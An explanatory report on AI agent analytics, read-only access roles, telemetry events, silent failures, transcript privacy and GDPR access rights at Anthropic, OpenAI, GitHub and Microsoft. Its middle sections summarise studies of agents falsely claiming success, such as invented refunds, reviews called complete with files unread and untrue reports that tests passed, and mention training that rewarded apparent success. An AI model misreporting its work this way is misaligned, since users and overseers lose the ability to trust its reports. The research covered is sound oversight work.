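Read-only analytics access lets people who aren't administrators view these figures, and often download them, without being able to change anything. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the role is called analytics viewer and covers the whole workspace. OpenAI suggests giving it to department heads accountable for adoption and to staff who prepare regular reports. GitHub's *Fine-grain permissions for Copilot usage metrics now available* (2025) introduced a similar role for Copilot. Until then, only enterprise administrators and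 billing managers could see the figures.

Programs access usage figures with a key. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, only the organisation's primary owner can create an analytics key, which has the `read:analytics` permission and gives access to data on the whole organisation. Customers who use Claude Code through Anthropic's developer platform fetch their figures with an Admin API key, which isn't specific to analytics.

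A read-only role can give access to conversations without giving access to usage figures. On OpenAI's developer platform, viewing token counts on the usage dashboard requires a permission that only organisation owners have by default, although they can add it to other roles. A project viewer, whose role is read-only, lacks this permission but can retrieve the messages in the project's stored conversations.

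Owners need to take the same care with keys for ChatGPT workspaces. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* describes a "Read only" preset that grants every read-only permission available in the workspace, and warns that some key permissions can expose sensitive content. An owner who only wants a spending chart should select permissions individually, as OpenAI recommends.

Both companies keep transcripts behind a separate interface, the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* explains that the compliance interface covers individual actions and the content of conversations, while the analytics interface returns aggregated metrics. These metrics can still include one row per person per day. A manager with analytics access can then see whose usage spiked, but has to ask someone with wider access what the agent was doing.

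The separation is less reliable for data that a company exports to its own systems. Unlike Claude Code, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, always includes prompts, tool call details and the user's email address in the events it exports. If a company classified both exports as "usage data" and gave the same people access to both, those people could read employees' prompts.

### What four companies offer

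Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub sell fairly similar analytics to employers. All three products can break usage down by person. GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) describes a view of one user's activity on a chosen day, meant to show where teams need training. The products differ more in what employees can see about themselves.

Microsoft's activity tab in Teams is closer to a trace. For each session, it shows what triggered the agent, the actions it took, a status such as "Completed" or "Failed", and sometimes an explanation of the agent's reasoning. Users can open their own sessions, and an agent's manager can open everyone's. Microsoft also writes that people who aren't managers "can't see the agent's activity", which presumably refers to other people's sessions. A list of actions would help the woman with the Lisbon tickets more than a token count, if the developer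 logged the booking and its date.

| Company | Who sees figures or activity for everyone | What they see about one person | What employees see about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Owners; on Enterprise plans also admins, except for spending | Tokens and spend by product and model | Their own usage by product, model and skill, only on usage-based Enterprise plans and unless an owner turns it off |
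| OpenAI | Owners, admins and analytics viewers | Messages, rank, active days, projects and tools used | Credits used, compared with their budget |
| GitHub | Enterprise admins, billing managers and holders of the metrics role | Copilot use on a given day | Credits used in the billing cycle |
| Microsoft | Agent managers and Microsoft 365 administrators | Sessions, with triggers and actions | Their own sessions |

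Employees have only recently gained some of this access. Anthropic has shown members their own usage by default since 11 July 2026. In the same month, GitHub's *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* (2026) announced that business users would see how many credits they had used. Previously, they saw only a percentage of their budget, which was useless to the many who had no budget. The list of agent sessions across a company remains more restricted than the usage figures. According to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*, only enterprise owners can see it, and they can view the last 24 hours.

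People who pay for their own subscription sometimes get more detail than employees do. GitHub shows individual subscribers which models they used and what each one cost, so they could spot an unexpected model, which an employee who sees only a total could not do. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* points individual subscribers to a dashboard and a `/status` command, which show how much they can still use. This helps them decide whether to start another job but gives them little information about the last one. An individual with some technical skill can also export Claude Code's metrics to her own system without an employer or administrator.

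### Whether read-only access is safe

A department head with read-only access to usage figures can't raise a spending limit, remove a colleague or turn off the logging, and neither can a thief who steals a key limited to analytics. That is a good reason to prefer read-only access to an administrator's account, but the figures could still harm the people they describe.

OpenAI's workspace analytics, for instance, doesn't show the text of messages, but its user report gives each person's name, email address, department, first and last active days and rank by number of messages. It also lists how many messages the person sent in each project, identified by a code, and the project report gives each code's project name and description. Suppose an analytics viewer combines the two reports and finds that Maria in human resources sent 43 messages last month in a project called "Redundancies, Lyon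 office". Without reading any of her messages, the viewer has learned something that the company wanted to keep quiet.

OpenAI protects small groups only in its chart of the kinds of work people do with ChatGPT, which leaves out groups of fewer than ten members. The user report has no such minimum, and the page's filters don't apply to it, so a manager who wants figures for one team gets figures for the whole workspace. On Anthropic's developer platform, everyone with the Developer role can see a dashboard that lists each colleague's spending and accepted lines of code for the month.

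Readers can also misinterpret these figures. GitHub sorts users into groups by how they engage with Copilot and relates these groups to the number of pull requests (proposals to merge code into a project). A person with low numbers may be resisting the tool, but may also be on leave or using it in a way the figures don't cover.

The measures can count against people who oversee their agents well. A developer who rejects a bad edit lowers her acceptance rate. If she changes more than 20% of the agent's code, Anthropic stops attributing that code to Claude Code, so her correction looks like reluctance to use the agent. OpenAI leaves out lines of code partly because counting them can encourage the wrong behaviour. Rewarding high acceptance rates can do the same, since the quickest way for a developer to raise hers is to approve everything without reading it.

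## How failures are recorded, and which failures leave no error

Companies can also chart their agents' errors, but an error count, like an acceptance rate, can improve while the work gets worse, because failures differ in what they leave in the records. Anthropic's monitoring manual documents an event for each of the first four kinds of failure in the table below. The last row is a silent failure, a wrong or unwanted result that the records show as a success.

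| What goes wrong with the Lisbon booking | Entry in Claude Code's events | Counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's servers are overloaded and never reply | `api_error`, after the last retry | Yes |
| The `book_flight` tool can't reach the airline's site | `tool_result`, with `success` false | Yes |
| The model refuses to continue | `api_refusal` | No |
| The woman taps "no" | `tool_decision`, with the decision `reject` | No |
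| The agent books Sunday instead of Saturday | `tool_result`, with `success` true | No |

### Failed requests and failed tool calls

By default, Claude Code retries a failed model request up to ten times and writes an `api_error` event only when it gives up. If ten attempts fail and the eleventh succeeds, the events contain no error, even though the user waited through every attempt. A company that also collects traces can see each attempt in the request's span.

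The error event records the number of attempts, but the count restarts at one if Claude Code sends the request again after a reply breaks off midway, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean that Claude Code gave up early. The event also doesn't show whether the session recovered. To find out, Anthropic suggests checking for a later model request in the same session.

When a tool fails, Claude Code records a category such as `Error:ENOENT`, which means a file doesn't exist. It adds the full error message only if someone has switched on tool details. The trace doesn't keep the output of a failed call, so it can lose important evidence. If a booking site charged the woman's card and then crashed, whatever it sent back before the crash could be the best evidence of the charge, but the trace would keep that only if the error message happened to include it.

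In traces, Claude Code marks an error on the span for a model request or a tool's execution, but never on the interaction span that contains them. So an engineer who lists only the top-level spans and filters for errors will get an empty list even if every tool call failed. For unexpected faults in the harness, Claude Code records the type of error without the message. It doesn't record these faults at all when a company runs it through Amazon Bedrock or the equivalent Google and Microsoft services.

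### Refusals and rejected actions

When the model refuses a request, the reply still arrives normally, with `refusal` as the reason the model stopped, so Claude Code writes an `api_refusal` event and no `api_error`. Anthropic's servers may already have passed the request to a different model. If that model answers, the user never sees the refusal, and the only sign of it is the `server_fallback_hop` field. If the second model also refuses, one turn can produce two refusal events, and a simple tally will count one blocked request twice.

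The event can include a category for the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio", but again only when tool details are turned on. The event also depends on the formal stop reason, so a model that declines in ordinary prose and then ends its turn probably doesn't trigger it.

When a user rejects an action, the tool never runs, so there is no `tool_result`. The rejection appears only in `tool_decision`, which has a separate value, `user_abort`, for a user who dismissed the prompt without answering. These entries are worth reading because each may show where a person noticed something wrong. An administrator who calculates a failure rate from tool results will miss them, so if an agent proposes ten bad payments and the user rejects all ten, the rate will include none of them.

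The number of recorded rejections can be higher than the number of decisions the user made. In agents built with Anthropic's SDK, `user_reject` also covers calls blocked by a rule in the user's settings, so ten rejections may come from a single decision.

### When the log itself is wrong

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, describes a silent failure. In the study, twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

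The log was wrong, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The participant needed to look at the cart, and Magentic-UI has a live view of the browser next to the log. This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza task, so it shows how such a mistake can happen but not how common it is.

Sometimes the false success comes from a tool. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent 15 public research APIs requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven of the APIs returned a success status code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one of these requests. One count was 691 times too large. Three APIs silently dropped a filter if its value had a typo, such as a malformed date. A flight search that did this would return flights for every day of the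 month, and the trace would show a successful call.

Dip and colleagues then planted similar faults in a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents to count the records that met certain conditions. Seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with faults, and three frontier models did so in 70.2%.

The response alone doesn't reveal this kind of fault, but two more queries can. The number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A:

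N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, and an agent queries the total, the number from women and the number from men. If the API ignores the filter for sex, all three queries return 120. The counts for women and men then add up to 240, twice the total, so at least one of the answers must be wrong.

The researchers had the harness run this check. Warning the agent barely helped, and the open-weight models still gave wrong counts in 70.1% of runs. They often mentioned the warning and reported the number anyway. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong counts to 18.2%, and having the harness withhold the suspect number reduced it to 1.7%. The agents rarely found the right count this way, but they seldom gave wrong ones. A user reading a trace can therefore find a clear warning directly above a confident wrong answer.

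Errors can also fail to reach the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. At least 28 times, an error signal never reached a person in a form they could act on. In the cases Wu considers most dangerous, the model turned the error into fluent, plausible text and delivered it to the user as if it were content. Wu studied only one system, but it had 4,286 automated tests, so a lack of testing is not the obvious explanation.

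### Agents that wrongly report success

In other cases the trace is accurate and the agent's final message is wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models, and compared the agents' closing messages with the databases they should have changed. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed to have succeeded. One airline agent told the customer that it had refunded $686 to her card, but the database had no record of the refund.

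False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani does not conclude that agents make fewer false claims when someone can check, because telecom was the only such setting, had only 15 false claims, and also differed from the others in other ways.

Advani also reports a much higher figure, 75.8%, for AppWorld, a collection of simulated personal tasks such as shopping and paying friends. This figure shouldn't be applied to current products because the runs used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. It also covers only failures in which the agent stated an outcome.

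Later models have the same problem, at least on demanding work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service. Eight of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in their developers' own harnesses. Each set of files was small enough to fit entirely in every model's context window.

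In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

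These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. But the problem has persisted after at least one attempt to fix it. OpenAI attributed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training that rewarded attempts that only looked successful, so it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

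Access to the trace would help here, though it would not have helped with the shopping cart. A user can compare the files the agent opened with the files in the folder without understanding billing software. She also needs the records of any second agents, which some harnesses store separately, or she may think a file went unread when a second agent read it.

Evidence from real work supports this. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that tests had passed when they hadn't. Objections became less frequent over the period, but the share that involved false reports grew.

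Malformed commands and similar operational errors made up 2.87% of the episodes. They were easier for agents to fix, since the tool usually returns an error at once. Among episodes with a visible resolution, agents corrected about 20% of these errors unprompted, compared with 3% of problems overall. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The method can't count false reports that the developer believed, so their true share may well be higher.

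Automated tests also miss some failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on security-related coding tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which security flaws escaped the usual checks.

### Where runs with several agents go wrong

Silent failures are also common when several agents share a task. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing such systems, classed 75.17% of failures as silent, meaning that the run finished normally but produced a plausible but unusable answer. Much later work starts from the classification in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which is based on 1,642 traces. It sorts 14 types of failure into three groups, which cover system design, coordination between agents and checking of the result.

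*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes persist through discussion between agents. The agents answered questions, read one another's answers and tried to agree over several rounds. In 94.9% of 3,211 failed runs, they failed to correct or recover from a mistake. In 83.4%, they reached agreement in a faulty way, such as by settling on an answer too early.

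In this study, 91.2% of a sample of successful runs contained at least one mistake. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed runs, at 35%. The runs differed most in how often agents kept a wrong view of the problem after the discussion should have changed it, which happened in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Someone who searches one of these traces for a mistake will nearly always find one, so finding one reveals little about whether the answer is right. Checking what the agents did after the mistake is more useful. The models in this study were open-weight and mostly small, so stronger ones may differ.

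It can also be hard to tell which agent was responsible. In one of the systems that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested, automated analysis correctly identified the agent at fault 53% of the time when the system processed data, but only 22% of the time when it worked on the web. This is probably because a failed script leaves a clear error, while a misleading search result looks like any other text.

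Finding failures is even harder if the agents belong to different people and keep their own private records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures specific to this arrangement, such as an agent never discovering that another could have helped. Neither agent's trace would contain an error in that case, because none of their actions failed.

### Checking the result outside the trace

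An agent can't get an error from an action it never attempts, so an agent with few errors may still have failed often. Suppose a travel company compares two agents over 1,000 bookings each, and one logs 80 errors while the other logs ten. The first may have run into faults on the airlines' sites, tried again and told customers when it couldn't book. The second may have told customers it had made bookings that it never attempted. In Advani's AppWorld data, agents that admitted failure had often tried to place the same order two or three times, while those that falsely claimed success had often looked up information without changing anything.

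Users can catch a failure that leaves no error by checking what the agent was supposed to change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends comparing the observed state of the world with the goal, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. For the Lisbon trip, the airline's confirmation would show Sunday the 13th even if the agent's closing message gave Saturday the 12th. The woman's card statement would show whether a retried payment had gone through twice, and a customer promised a refund can check their own statement for it. If an agent reports adding 300 invoices to a spreadsheet, its user can open the file and count the rows.

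The check has to be independent of whatever caused the mistake. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, repeating a faulty query returned the same wrong number, and only a different query exposed the error. Similarly, if the woman asks the agent to read and summarise the confirmation, she is relying on the model again, so she should open the email herself.

Outside checks also have limits. A receipt shows which flight the agent bought but not whether it passed over a cheaper one. In the fruit fly case, the laboratory found the shortcut only in the trace. A user who can see both the result and the trace can catch faults that would not be visible in just one of them.

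### What happens when a user reports a failure

When a customer connects directly to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically sends operational errors to Sentry, an error-monitoring service, unless the customer has opted out. If an agent makes a wrong booking without raising an error, that doesn't trigger a report, so somebody has to notice the mistake and tell the provider.

Anthropic's *Data usage* describes what users send the company when they give feedback. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including any code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The user can also choose to open a public issue on GitHub. Claude Code's short satisfaction survey sends only a rating, but it may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the session. If the user agrees, Claude Code removes only recognisable access keys, then uploads the transcript, any subagent transcripts and the raw session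 log. Anthropic keeps these uploads for up to six months.

A user who reports one bad step through `/feedback` therefore also sends Anthropic the rest of the conversation, which may include a client's data. Since Claude Code deletes transcripts from the user's computer after 30 days by default, Anthropic may have the only copy for most of the five years. `/feedback` is off by default for companies that run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or through Google's or Microsoft's equivalent.

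Anthropic doesn't promise to reply to the report or describe a way for the user to find out whether it identified the fault. A GitHub issue gives the company a place to answer, but the user has to describe the failure in public.

Anthropic lets a company send survey ratings to the company's own collection server with the session's identifier attached, so an administrator can look up the sessions that staff rated badly. This is probably a better way to find silent failures than counting errors, but it works only if the user notices the problem. The participant in the Microsoft study who believed all three items were in the cart would have had no reason to give a bad rating.

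## Access limited to one's own records, and its privacy limits

Ordinary users normally get self-scoped access, meaning they can see only the records of their own use. A user who notices that her agent booked the wrong day therefore usually can't find out whether it has made the same mistake for anyone else. Microsoft's activity tab in Teams applies this limit to everyone except an agent's manager.

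The main argument for this rule is that the records are private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed health topics with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. An agent's trace can reveal more than a chat because it may also include the emails, files and web pages the agent opened.

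Self-scoped access also shows each record to the person best placed to judge it. The woman with the Lisbon tickets knows she wanted to fly on Saturday, but an administrator who opened the same trace without her prompt would have no reason to question a Sunday flight.

### What one person's records can't show

Suppose a fault makes the agent book the wrong day in 1 session out of 200, at random. The chance that a user with 20 sessions meets it at least once is:

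1 − (199/200)^20 ≈ 9.5%

An organisation with 10,000 sessions should expect about 50 cases of the fault. If those sessions came from 500 people with 20 each, about 48 people would encounter the fault, but only about two would encounter it more than once. The other 46 would each have one wrong booking, and many would probably assume they had mistyped the date. A single user would need 139 sessions to have a 50% chance of encountering the fault. These figures are optimistic, because they include wrong bookings that users don't notice.

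Real faults are often less random. If an agent gets dates wrong only for people whose calendar week starts on Sunday, a user with that setting might see the fault every week while most people never see it. Without anyone else's sessions to compare, she would struggle to work out that the setting was the cause. Unequal treatment is even harder to spot. If an agent offers customers in one district worse fares, each customer's record contains only their own fare.

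### Pooled figures and minimum group sizes

A company can show users some of what happens beyond their own records by publishing pooled statistics, such as the share of last month's bookings that customers cancelled within an hour. To protect individuals, it can withhold any figure that covers too few people.

A minimum group size doesn't always prevent re-identification. Suppose an office has 51 employees and its dashboard withholds figures for groups of fewer than 50. The dashboard shows that the 51 employees had seven agent sessions about medical appointments. A filter for people who have worked there for at least a year leaves 50 employees and four sessions. Both groups meet the minimum, but anyone who knows which colleague joined within the past year can subtract one figure from the other and learn that the newcomer had three of the sessions.

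Differential privacy is a stronger protection. It adds random noise to results so that they hardly depend on whether any one record is in the data. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) applies it to groups of similar records. The method adds a random whole number z to the size of each group, with this probability:

Pr(z) = (1 − e^−ε) / (1 + e^−ε) × e^(−ε|z|)

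A smaller ε means more noise. The method then releases a summary only if the noisy size is at least 50. If ε is 1, for example, a group of 50 would pass 73% of the time and a group of 49 would pass 27%. Someone who sees the summary therefore can't be sure whether the 50th person was in the group. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so if each session counts as a record, the newcomer with three sessions gets weaker protection than a colleague with one.

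Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use its chatbot Claude, relies on several informal safeguards. One model extracts the topic of each chat and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar chats and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 chats. A second model summarises each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for any remaining personal details. The grouped data keeps much of its value. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) found that Clio's groups gave similar results to individual chats for many questions, such as how much different occupations use AI.

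The safeguards can fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations. They simulated an outsider who could add chats to the pool and knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats, with almost no false answers, and the model that checks for leaks missed major leaks.

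Anthropic began letting outside researchers run studies with Clio in August 2026. It reported that its hired testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants chats to expose someone. Both findings can be true, because they assume different attackers. The attack also exposes a smaller share of chats as the pool grows, so it would be harder to carry out against a real pool of millions. But people's privacy then depends on the size of the pool, without a formal guarantee. *Urania* (2025) offers one, partly by releasing only keywords that several conversations share.

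Stronger privacy protection would not help much with the 1-in-200 fault. It should appear about ten times among 2,000 sessions, so a minimum group size of 50 would remove it from the results. Even with 10,000 sessions, there would be only about an even chance of reaching 50 cases. Users can learn about common faults from pooled figures, but someone with access to individual sessions has to look for the rare ones.

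### Other people's data in a user's own transcript

Limiting users to their own records works best when those records concern nobody else, but an agent's records often include information about other people. If a user's agent searches her inbox for the dates of a conference, the trace may include a colleague's email about sick leave. If a customer service employee uses an agent to look up an order, the transcript may include the customer's address.

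Anthropic warns that Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool to a transcript on the user's computer, including file contents, command output and pasted text. The transcripts are unencrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. If the agent reads a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, those secrets go into the transcript. A malicious program running under the user's account could then find them without opening the original file.

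Anthropic suggests several ways to reduce the exposure of secrets in transcripts. A user can forbid the agent to read files that hold credentials, have Claude Code delete transcripts sooner, or stop it from writing them at all. Forbidding the reads leaves an investigator the most to work with, because the rest of the trace is kept. Turning transcripts off keeps secrets out of them, but leaves the user with no transcript to check when a booking goes wrong.

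Deleting transcripts may not remove every copy. Claude Code's `purge` command deletes a project's transcripts but not any heap snapshots, which are copies of the program's memory saved for debugging. A snapshot contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held at the time.

Removing names from a transcript isn't enough to make it anonymous. A record that mentions an orthodontist who is moving her practice from Leeds to Lisbon probably identifies her to anyone who knows her. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of multi-turn conversations with AI, makes this point about conversation logs in general, so it recommends collecting less and restricting who can read the logs.

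### What default redaction costs an investigator

When Claude Code exports records to a company's own systems, it leaves out most of the content unless someone turns on the settings that include it.

| Left out by default | What remains | What an investigator can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts | Length | Whether the action matched the request |
| Text of replies | Length | Whether the agent described its work truthfully |
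| Tool inputs, including commands | Size, duration, and success or failure | Which date the agent sent, or which command the user rejected |
| Tool results | Size | What the agent saw before it acted |
| Names of outside tools that users add | The placeholder `mcp_tool` | Which service received the data |

For the Lisbon booking, the default export would record that the prompt was 64 characters long and that a tool call succeeded. It would also record the size of the tool's input in bytes, but "2026-12-12" and "2026-12-13" are the same length, so the right and wrong bookings would look identical.

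Turning on tool details would reveal the date, but the same setting exports shell commands in full, including any passwords in them. Exporting prompts also exports replies unless the administrator blocks them separately. To mask prompts before storing them, a company has to mask both `prompt` and its copy, `prompt_text`, because masking only one leaves the text readable in the other.

An administrator can choose these settings for the whole company. Files in a shared code project can't turn on content capture, so a developer who downloads someone else's project doesn't start exporting her prompts by accident.

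A company can investigate a complaint without capturing everything. If it records tool details but not prompts, its copy contains the Sunday date, and the woman can supply the request from her transcript. This keeps her prompts out of the central store until she chooses to share one. This approach works only if she notices the problem while her transcript still exists, and it's less useful when the company suspects the user of misconduct.

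### Agents that a whole team shares

A user's own records are harder to define when several people use one agent in the same conversation. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat program Slack, anyone in a channel can start a task by mentioning Claude, and anyone else can redirect it by replying. In Anthropic's example, Jordan asks for the open tasks before a product launch. The agent reads 14 threads that colleagues wrote, and four minutes after the request Sam tells it to add vendor quotes. The session therefore involves Jordan, who started it, Sam, who changed it, and the colleagues who wrote most of what the agent read.

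An earlier version of the Slack app avoided this problem because each person linked a personal account. In Claude Tag channels, the agent works under accounts that belong to the organisation. Anthropic argues that this makes audits cleaner, since the agent's actions appear in other systems under an account the security team already knows. The agent's access also stays the same whoever asks. But an investigator who finds a deleted file there sees only the organisation's account and has to trace the request back to a person. This is fairly easy for code changes, which link to the Slack thread, but can take more work for other tasks because Anthropic offers "no per-action log of every task and who asked".

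Even a label that names a person can mislead. When the agent posts from a thread into another channel, the post carries the name of whoever last addressed the agent in that thread. If Jordan asked for an announcement and Sam then corrected a typo, the post could appear under Sam's name.

People also have limited control over what they contribute to a shared record. If someone edits a message in a thread where the agent is working, the transcript keeps both versions, and it also keeps deleted messages that the agent has read. Anthropic treats messages from guests, such as a client invited to the channel, as the organisation's data too. If a client deletes a Slack message about their budget after the agent has read it, the budget stays in a transcript that belongs to another company.

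One advantage of sharing for oversight is that everyone in the channel can read the threads where the agent works, so colleagues can catch faults in one another's tasks. If 19 people each ran 20 sessions in one channel, the 1-in-200 fault would have an 85% chance of appearing there at least once, compared with 9.5% in one person's 20 sessions. For work that nobody else should see, a user can send the agent a direct message. The agent then runs under her own account, and the session is clearly hers.

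### When the employer can see more than the worker

Limiting employees to their own records doesn't limit what their employer can see. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes how security and compliance teams can retrieve a full transcript of each session, including prompts, replies and tool activity. According to Anthropic, they can also retrieve sessions from its browser agent and its add-ins for office software. These transcripts reveal much more than the company's audit logs, which list who did what and when but contain no prompts or replies.

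Employers have good reasons to want this access. If an agent sends customer data to the wrong address, somebody has to find out how, and the employee may not have noticed or may not want to admit it. But the transcripts cover far more than faults. If an employee asks an agent to help word a complaint about her manager, her employer can retrieve that conversation. If a dispute comes up after Claude Code has deleted her local copy, the employer may be the only one with the evidence.

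The employer can also compare her with her colleagues, which she can't do herself. If a manager says that her agent makes twice as many mistakes as other people's, she can check her own sessions, but she can't see whether the others do simpler work or whether the manager counted retries as mistakes. The manager could also get a false impression of what she asked for, because Microsoft includes an AI-generated title and summary with each session, and the summary may be wrong.

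Employees who know about this monitoring may move sensitive questions to a personal account, where the employer can't oversee the agent. Employers can at least start by telling staff what they record. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, does this for its own AI system. In its privacy notice, it lists prompts, responses, security logs and billing logs among the data it collects about users, and states that it monitors for abuse.

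### Finding out who has read a transcript

A user who knows that other people can read her transcripts may want to find out whether anyone has. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log for eligible organisations that records each time an Anthropic employee views the organisation's stored data. Anthropic restricts such views to safety reviews and incident response. The entries go to the organisation's compliance feed, so a user would have to ask her employer whether Anthropic staff had viewed her session. The log covers only Anthropic's staff, so it wouldn't show whether her own manager had opened the transcript.

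People who use AI products as private individuals often learn less. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI pays contractors to read and rate real chats. The reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI first filters the chats for personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users about human review, the company pointed to a help page only after the story came out.

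Other companies have similar arrangements. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information. Users can learn from a general notice like Google's that someone might read their chats, but not whether anyone has read theirs.

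### What data-protection law lets a person ask for

In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation processes about them. They are also entitled to know why the organisation processes the data, who has received it and, where possible, how long the organisation will keep it. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If an employee books a work trip through their employer's AI agent, the controller is probably the employer.

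The leading judgment on access to logs is *Pankki S* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. An employee of a Finnish bank who was also a customer learned that colleagues had looked up his customer data several times in late 2013. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank said the reason was a suspected conflict of interest, but refused to name the employees.

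The court decided that he had a right to the dates and purposes of the look-ups, but no general right to the names of employees who had followed the bank's instructions. People can get such names only if the names are essential for exercising their rights, and even then the controller has to take the employees' rights into account. People who doubt the explanation they get can complain to the data-protection authority, which can demand the rest of the information.

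The same reasoning should allow an employee to ask when and why her employer opened her agent transcripts. It should also help a customer whose file a company's agent has opened. An agent has no privacy to protect, so the company would have less reason to withhold the agent's identity than an employee's.

The CJEU's judgment also requires the copy to be a full and faithful reproduction of the personal data, so a travel company couldn't just reply with a general description such as "we processed your booking details". The controller must hand over whole documents or database extracts when the data would make no sense without them. The woman would have a strong claim to the date in the tool's input, because it relates directly to her, but not necessarily to every technical entry in the trace.

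A copy provided under Article 15 must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, which include trade secrets. Giving Jordan the transcript of a shared Slack session, for example, could expose what Sam and a dozen colleagues wrote. The court calls for a balance between access and these rights, and says the result should not be a refusal to provide everything. An employer could black out Sam's personal details and still give Jordan the requests, actions and results. A provider might cite trade secrets to withhold an agent's system instructions, but that would not justify withholding the user's own prompts.

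European authorities have dealt with access requests to AI companies, but the published outcomes have largely not covered agent traces. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for their personal data, including any it had used for training. In October 2024, after the regulator had stepped in, OpenAI supplied a copy of the data it held. It explained that its training data isn't indexed by person, so it could search for an email address but couldn't find every mention of someone. The parties settled, so the case sets no rule. OpenAI's explanation also wouldn't easily apply to session records, because companies normally store those under an account or session identifier.

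noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint about inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT and the difficulty of getting access to that data. The complaint might lead to a ruling, but noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the case as pending 19 months after filing.

Enforcement is generally slow. The Austrian authority took five and a half years to order YouTube to comply with an access request, noyb (2025) reported. noyb also found that companies ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the requests it reviewed, according to Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures*. noyb campaigns on this issue and the requests may not be typical, but a user who needs her trace in time to cancel a flight probably shouldn't rely on Article 15. Large penalties can also be overturned. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome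 annulled the fine in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

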